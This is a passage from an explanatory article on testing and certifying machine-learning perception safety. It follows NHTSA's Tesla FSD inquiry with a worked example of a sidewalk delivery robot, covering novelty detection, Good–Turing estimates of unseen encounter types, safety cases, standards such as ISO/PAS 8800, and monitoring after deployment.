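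The request also covers a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Fog and glare affect radar far less than cameras, so radar could have provided the independent measurement that Sinha and colleagues' method requires.

The driver is currently the independent part of the system. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. In a more recent crash, on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators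 have not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing yet connects the crash to the visibility detector. If the driver's account is right, even an early alert would have helped only if it had woken him.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August 2026. Tesla does not appear to have published them, and Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way after the Fairfield crash.

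## What testing would justify trust in such a guarantee

Suppose a company runs delivery robots on the sidewalks of one city and wants to expand to a second. Each robot drives at up to 1.5 metres a second, finds people and obstacles with a camera network, and stops when a novelty detector raises an alarm. In the first city, the company certified with 95 percent confidence that the robots fail on at most 1 in 10,000 accepted encounters. An encounter is one meeting with a person, animal, vehicle or obstacle, from first sight until the robot has passed. A failure is any contact, or any pass closer than a preset distance.

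The certificate describes the first city, so the company has to test each of the five premises again in the second.

| Assumption | Evidence | Result that would refute it | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calibration proves a failure rate among accepted encounters | About 30,000 independent accepted encounters in the new city without a failure, at a fixed threshold | Enough failures to push the bound above 1 in 10,000, or signs that someone tuned the threshold on the same trials | Collect new trials, or claim a higher rate |
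| The detector flags enough novel encounters | Miss rates on kinds of shift that played no part in its design, and an estimate of how often new types appear | A kind of shift with a miss rate above the limit | Exclude that kind from the operating domain, or add a sensor that detects it |
| The network is reliable on what the detector accepts | Human review of randomly chosen accepted encounters | Repeated errors on familiar encounters, such as people stepping out between parked vans | Retrain the network or slow down in such places, then test again |
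| Accepted encounters resemble those in the calibration data | Comparison of types, weather and novelty scores by district and season | A condition that is much more common than in calibration and has more failures | Stop relying on the bound and recalibrate |
| An alarm leads to safety in time | Staged encounters, with measurements from the alarm to standstill | A stop that comes too late, or one in the middle of a road crossing | Lower the speed, change the route or bring in a remote operator |

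The team should fill in the third column before the first trial, because after a bad result it is easy to argue that the day was exceptional. During the trials, an attendant with a stop button walks beside each robot. Each press counts as a failure unless a replay shows that the robot had already begun to brake.

### One dog, three hundred frames

At 30 frames a second, a dog that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames. The team should count these 300 frames as one encounter because consecutive frames are closely correlated.

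At 20 encounters an hour, 30,000 encounters take 1,500 robot-hours. Twenty robots working eight hours a day could finish in ten days, but those ten days might all be dry and fall outside the school holidays. Spreading the same hours over a year samples many more conditions.

Encounters on the same trip are still related, because they share the light, the neighbourhood and the dirt on the lens. If each trip has m encounters and the failures of any two of them have correlation ρ, then n encounters are worth about

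n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 40 encounters per trip and a correlation of only 0.05, 30,000 encounters are worth about 10,000. However, a team that has seen no failures has no data from which to estimate ρ. It can avoid the problem by counting trips. If 750 independent trips of 40 encounters each pass without a failure, the team can be 95 percent confident that at most 1 trip in 250 contains one.

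Safety requirements can contain the same confusion between frames and encounters. In an example from *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) starts with how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and ends with a requirement that its network detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. If all signs stay in view equally long, a network can meet this requirement by detecting 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and missing the other sign in every frame. The car would then drive past one stop sign in twenty. Hawkins notes that the car has several chances to see each sign, but these chances help only if the network's errors are spread across different signs.

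### Leaving out one kind of shift at a time

Hodge and colleagues warn that a detector may do well on the kinds of novel data its developers knew about and badly on others. A test with new fog recordings is therefore weak evidence if the team used other fog recordings to set the threshold. The robot team needs results for kinds of shift that had no influence on the detector.

A team can test a detector on kinds of input it wasn't designed around by leaving out one whole kind at a time. Suppose the team has recordings of eight kinds: rain, low sun, darkness, dirt on the lens, animals, fallen goods, roadworks and people in costume. It sets aside all the animal recordings and makes every design decision without them, including the choice of features, score, sample outliers and threshold. Then it runs the finished detector on those recordings and notes the share of encounters without a timely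 alarm. It repeats the procedure for each of the other seven kinds.

The team should report all eight miss rates. If they are 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15, 30 and 75 percent, the average is 20 percent, but the detector misses three quarters of the encounters in the worst category.

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction gives a rough idea of what to expect from a ninth kind. If all nine kinds were exchangeable, the probability that the ninth had a higher miss rate than each of the other eight would be at most 1 in 9. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would require testing 19 kinds. But the team chose kinds that it could think of and had recordings of, so the next unexpected kind is not exchangeable with them, and the real probability may be higher.

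Several mistakes can spoil such a test. If the team leaves out snow but keeps sleet, the detector has in effect already seen snow, so closely related kinds have to be left out together. A foundation model may have learned about animals from its pretraining data, and Hodge and colleagues point out that this can compromise an evaluation. The test also loses its value if the developers see the result for animals and then change the detector to improve it, so a separate group should keep a few more kinds secret until the design is final. Hodge and colleagues also follow the principle that independent testers verify a model with data its developers did not have.

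The company will probably build its final detector using all eight kinds. The eight results then measure how well its design method handles an unknown kind, and only the secret kinds test the detector it installs.

### Simulated novelty comes from a list

Simulation is the obvious way to get more novel encounters, but it can include only the kinds of obstacle that someone thought to model. All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* praises simulation because it can expose a system to millions of edge cases overnight. For the robot, a simulator with 50 obstacle models, 20 kinds of weather and 1,000 positions can produce a million scenes, but they still contain only 50 kinds of obstacle. If nobody thought of two people carrying a large mirror across the sidewalk, the robot will not meet them in any of these scenes.

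Generative models do not remove this limit. Hodge and colleagues observe that synthetic data start from the existing dataset, and that a team can ask for more data only where it has already noticed a gap. Synthetic data can also, they add, reinforce biases or spread noise already present. An image generator may well produce objects that nobody on the team thought of, but it draws them from its own training data, and there is no reason to expect them to appear as often as unexpected objects do in the new city.

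Simulation is much better for studying known dangers. The team can vary the distance at which a dog appears to find out when the alarm comes too late, without the cruelty and delay of testing with real dogs. It can also repeat a recorded near miss a thousand times with different lighting. Neither test measures how often the detector misses objects the team has not imagined.

The team can widen its list by asking people who know the new city, such as postal workers, street cleaners and wheelchair users. They will name things that the engineers would not. To find more, the team has to send the robot out and record what it encounters.

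### Estimating how often something new will turn up

A pilot with an attendant can show how much the list still lacks. Suppose the team records 10,000 independent encounters in the new city and sorts them into types, such as "adult walking", "dog on a lead" or "person carrying furniture". Most types appear many times, but 20 appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of future encounters that will be of a type not yet seen is

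(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of encounters) = 20 / 10,000 = 0.2 percent.

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the general problem as drawing coloured balls from an urn and asking about the colours that have not appeared.

One can see why it works by removing each of the 10,000 encounters in turn and checking whether its type occurs among the other 9,999. It does for all but 20, and each of those 20 would have been of a new type if it had come last. The probability that a random encounter is of a new type, given 9,999 others, is therefore about 20 in 10,000.

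The algebra confirms this. A type with probability p appears exactly once in n independent encounters with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives

E[types seen once] / n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

and the right side is the probability that an encounter belongs to a type absent from n − 1 others. *Forking* (2026) states the same identity and notes that it is exact on average, apart from the shift by one encounter, which is negligible here. A single pilot can still be lucky or unlucky. If the number of such types varies like a Poisson count, a result of 20 is compatible with an expected number between about 12 and 31, or a share of 0.12 to 0.31 percent.

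The estimate depends on how the team defines a type. It is lower if the team puts every animal in one type than if it distinguishes breeds, leads, weather and distance. If every encounter is its own type, the estimate is 100 percent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect with motion-sensor recordings from two people. The same 1,533 time windows contain 14 states if a state is just an activity, 44 if it also includes the sensor's tilt, and 78 if it includes movement intensity as well. As the definition became finer, a larger share of the data fell into states with little support.

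Seeing a state once is also weak evidence that a system can handle it, so Pal and colleagues extend the idea to states seen fewer than τ times. With a still finer definition of a state, they report that about 95 percent of the probability lies in states observed fewer than five times. That figure is a poor guide to real use because they calculated it from observed frequencies, which give every unseen state a probability of zero, and because consecutive time windows in the public recordings overlap by half. But the result does depend on how states are defined, so the robot team should fix its types of encounter before the pilot. A sensible rule is to count two encounters as the same type if they call for the same response and are about equally hard for the robot to recognise.

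The encounters also have to be independent. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an example in which every symbol in a sequence appears two or more times in a row. If each symbol appears two or three times with equal probability, and the supply of symbols is very large, the next one is new about 40 percent of the time. But only the first and last symbols can appear exactly once, because the sequence may cut off their runs, so the Good–Turing estimate of that probability is close to zero. Video frames repeat objects in the same way. If a dog appears in 300 consecutive frames, a team that counted frames would record 300 sightings instead of one, and would wrongly conclude from such counts that the car had almost nothing new left to encounter in the city.

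The estimate applies only while conditions in the city stay the same. A pilot in June gives no estimate for snow, a carnival or a scooter company that opens in September. Someone also has to examine the recordings independently of the camera network, because a dog that the network labels as pavement would otherwise be missing from the list of encounters.

### From new types to a limit on misses

The pilot also tests the detector on novelty that nobody imagined, because every type missing from the first city's data was new to the detector when the robot first met it. The pilot might contain 60 such types. If the team left the detector unchanged throughout and it missed 15 of the 60 first encounters, its miss rate was 25 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 15 to 38 percent. Types that have not yet appeared are probably rarer, and the detector may do worse on them.

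The team can put these figures into the earlier formula for deployed failures. Suppose the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 holds for every type seen so far, 0.2 percent of encounters are of unseen (novel) types, and the robot fails on half of the novel encounters it accepts. If the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar encounters and misses 25 percent of novel ones, the failure rate among accepted encounters is about 3.6 in 10,000. To keep it within 2 in 10,000, the miss rate would have to be below about 9.5 percent. The team can use this as its limit in the tests on left-out kinds.

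After 30,000 accepted encounters in the new city without a failure, the team no longer needs this calculation for current conditions, because those encounters include new types at their natural rate.

### Tying acceptance to the operating domain

Cheng and colleagues restrict acceptance to inputs that the network is certain about and that fall inside the operating domain people have specified. A team can check these two restrictions separately, since neither depends on how the operating domain and the region of certainty overlap. To check the operating domain restriction, the robot team would drive the robot by remote control in places and conditions outside its domain, such as at night or in snow, and look for accepted encounters. A single accepted encounter violates the requirement as written. In practice the team will find some, so it will have to set a permitted share and estimate the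 actual share as it would any other miss rate.

Some limits of the domain do not appear in camera images. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a system restricted to Munich. An ordinary detector is unlikely to tell a street in Munich from one in another German city, so they recommend describing the domain by attributes such as the weather and the features of pedestrians. The robot can check its location more easily by comparing its satellite position with a map, so the image detector only has to handle conditions that are visible in images.

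A detector that flags everything meets both restrictions, so the team also needs a limit on needless stops. Hodge and colleagues recommend requirements that developers can measure, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector". For the robot, the requirement might be to flag 90 percent of encounters on the left-out kinds in time to stop, while stopping for at most 1 in 200 familiar encounters. Needless stops are also a safety problem if the robot blocks a wheelchair ramp.

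### From test results to a safety case

The usual way to present this evidence is a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence together with a structured chain of arguments that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. The robot's safety case would begin with a claim such as "the robot rarely injures anyone on the sidewalks of this city by day". It would then list the five premises, the test results for each, and the assumptions on which the tests rely.

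Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for such arguments and add the idea of a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For the claim that the detector flags unfamiliar animals, a recording of a goat that it accepted would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater removes the support for the claim without showing that it is false, as when the team learns that its foundation model was pretrained on thousands of images of goats. Searching for both kinds is more useful than adding another favourable test result, because one undercutting defeater can make a whole set of results irrelevant.

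Their template for monitors also has three guards, which check the environment and the system's health and behaviour. A novelty detector can at best cover part of this. The robot would need something else to detect a loose wheel or a planner that keeps steering towards the kerb.

It is much less clear how to combine several uncertain pieces of evidence into one degree of confidence. Cheng and colleagues suggest Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines degrees of belief and lets some belief stay uncommitted. Bloomfield and colleagues consider calculating confidence still a research topic, and expect that engineers will often have to judge in words whether doubts have become insignificant. For the robot, a judgment in words is probably more honest, because the team can calculate its confidence that a binomial bound holds but not its confidence that the list of types is sensible.

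Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. They cite the concern that general safety-case patterns do not show how the assurance of a learned component affects the assurance of the whole system. A safety case for the robot should therefore go beyond the detector's score and establish what the robot would have done in each encounter the detector missed.

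### What standards and guidance require

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though no part has broken, as when a camera works as designed but cannot see against low sun. Henriksson summarises its goal as reducing the risk of encountering unknown unsafe scenarios. The Good–Turing estimate suits this goal well because it measures how often unknown scenarios still occur, though not how many of them are unsafe. In 2023 Henriksson objected that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, explains how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning.

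ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024 and already lists it as due for revision. Its final draft, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), includes sections on assurance arguments, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, and virtual and physical testing. According to Hawkins, developers have to define the input space, report any part where the system does not meet its safety requirements, and specify measures that keep it safe in operation. These duties fit a novelty detector closely. In his example, a filter in front of the network can reject images that are too dark or too noisy and trigger a safe state. But the figures of 95 percent and 80 metres come from his analysis of a hypothetical car, and a robot team would have to derive its own.

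UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, leaves even more of the method to the developer. Bloomfield and colleagues group it with approaches that set high-level objectives and call for a structured safety case, but don't prescribe exactly how to meet them. This flexibility helps with new technology, but the result then depends on how hard the assessor looks for defeaters.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It extended the guidance from systems that assist people to systems that work with them in a team (AIN, 2024). The paper centres on "learning assurance", the evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and it distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the learned part. An earlier study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss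 developer of flight software, devotes a chapter of its safety assessment to out-of-distribution inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), however, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the system into evidence about the learned part.

EASA has since begun to turn this guidance into formal specifications, proposing a first set in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. The consultation ran for three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

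A careful company could borrow a structure for the argument and a duty to keep monitoring from these documents, though none of them was written for a sidewalk robot. It would still need its own tests to show that its detector catches enough novel encounters.

### Finding failures that raised no alarm

After release, alarms are the easiest events to log, but silent failures don't trigger them. If the company saves recordings only when the detector raises an alarm, it will collect many recordings of harmless puddles and none of silent failures, such as a dog misclassified as pavement.

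The underlying difficulty is that the robot has no correct answers to check its outputs against. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies and found that correct labels are often unavailable in operation, so developers watch for drift in the inputs or outputs instead. Drift can warn the robot team that conditions no longer match the calibration data, but it cannot reveal an error the network has always made, such as being wrong about glass doors.

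The team therefore needs to review accepted encounters as well. If the fleet has a million accepted encounters a year and the certified rate is correct, up to about 100 are failures. A reviewer who checks a random 1 percent would find one of those on average. Reviewing encounters with bumper contacts, complaints or disagreements between the camera and a laser scanner finds failures much more efficiently, but misses any that left no such trace, so it is best to combine the two methods. Suppose the team reviews all 5,000 encounters with a disagreement and finds 12 failures, then reviews a random 1 percent of the rest and finds one. That one represents about 100, so the estimate for the year is 112 failures, or 1.1 in 10,000. The estimate is very uncertain, because one more failure in the random sample would have raised it to 212.

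For every reviewed encounter, the log should contain the novelty score, the threshold, the software version and several seconds of raw sensor data. Gaps in these records are hard to fill later, as the US regulator found when it tried to count Tesla's crashes despite gaps in the company's data and labelling. Hodge and colleagues want systems to log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. The robot team could decide, for example, to suspend the guarantee after ten failures in 50,000 randomly drawn and reviewed encounters. At the certified rate, the team would expect at most five failures, and the chance of seeing ten or more would be only about 3 percent.

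### Testing again after every update

Each new version of the perception network needs retesting together with the detector and the fallback. Hodge and colleagues likewise call for updating the model, the detector and the safety case together when conditions shift. Repeating 1,500 robot-hours of trials for a monthly update would be expensive, but much of the testing can use recordings.

The team can run the new network and detector on stored encounters from earlier trials, including every accepted failure. This quickly shows whether an old problem has returned. The results can support a new failure bound only if they come from encounters the developers have not used for training or tuning, so part of the archive has to be kept out of development. That part also gradually loses its value as evidence if the developers use its results to choose between versions.

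Replay also can't show how people respond to the new version. If it stops later or passes closer, pedestrians will move differently from those in the recordings. The team can first run the new version on the robots without control of the wheels, which tests its perception on fresh encounters. They can then repeat a smaller number of attended trips with the new version driving. Until those trips are complete, the old version and its certificate can stay in service.

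### Failure rates too low to test

Testing of this kind can support a rate of 1 in 10,000. The usual objection is that serious injuries have to be far rarer, and no test programme can show such a low rate. To show a rate of 1 in 100 million encounters at 95 percent confidence, the company would need about 300 million encounters without a serious injury. A hundred robots, each with 20 encounters an hour, would take 17 years of continuous driving to collect them. By then the city and the software would have changed many times, and the early trials would no longer represent the robot in service.

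The objection is correct about testing alone, but developers have two good replies. One is to add a sensor that works on a different principle. If the camera and its detector fail silently in 1 in 10,000 encounters, and a short-range laser scanner misses 1 in 1,000 of those cases, both fail in 1 in 10 million encounters. Showing this directly would take 30 million encounters. Measuring the laser's miss rate separately would take about 3,000 camera failures, which the team would have to stage, again working from a list.

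A common cause of failure can also remove most of the benefit. If 2 percent of the camera's silent failures involve clear glass, which the laser may also miss, the combined rate is at least 1 in 500,000, twenty times the calculated rate. An ultrasonic sensor would detect the glass, and a pressure-sensitive bumper responds to almost anything solid, but only after contact.

The other reply is to restrict the robot's operation so that physics limits the harm it can do. At 1.5 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot stops within 0.9 metres, so a simple sensor with a range of one metre is enough to avoid any stationary obstacle it can detect. If everything fails and the robot hits something at this speed, a 40-kilogram robot has a kinetic energy of 45 joules, about one three-thousandth of that of a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h.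 This argument needs no estimate of how often the network errs. It is much weaker at road crossings, where the danger comes from other vehicles, so the company might allow crossings only at traffic lights and with a remote operator watching.

Restricting where and when the system operates can also reduce encounters with unseen types. Suppose that 12 of the 20 types seen once in the pilot appeared after dark or on road crossings, and that these conditions accounted for 1,000 of the 10,000 encounters. Excluding them leaves 8 such types in 9,000 encounters and lowers the estimated share of unseen types from 0.2 to 0.09 percent. If the team chose the restriction after looking at the results, it would have to confirm this estimate with new encounters, for the same reason that it can't tune a threshold on its calibration trials. Hodge and colleagues add that a narrower domain limits where a system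 can be used. For the company, that means no deliveries after dark, which in winter includes late afternoon, when most of its customers may want them.
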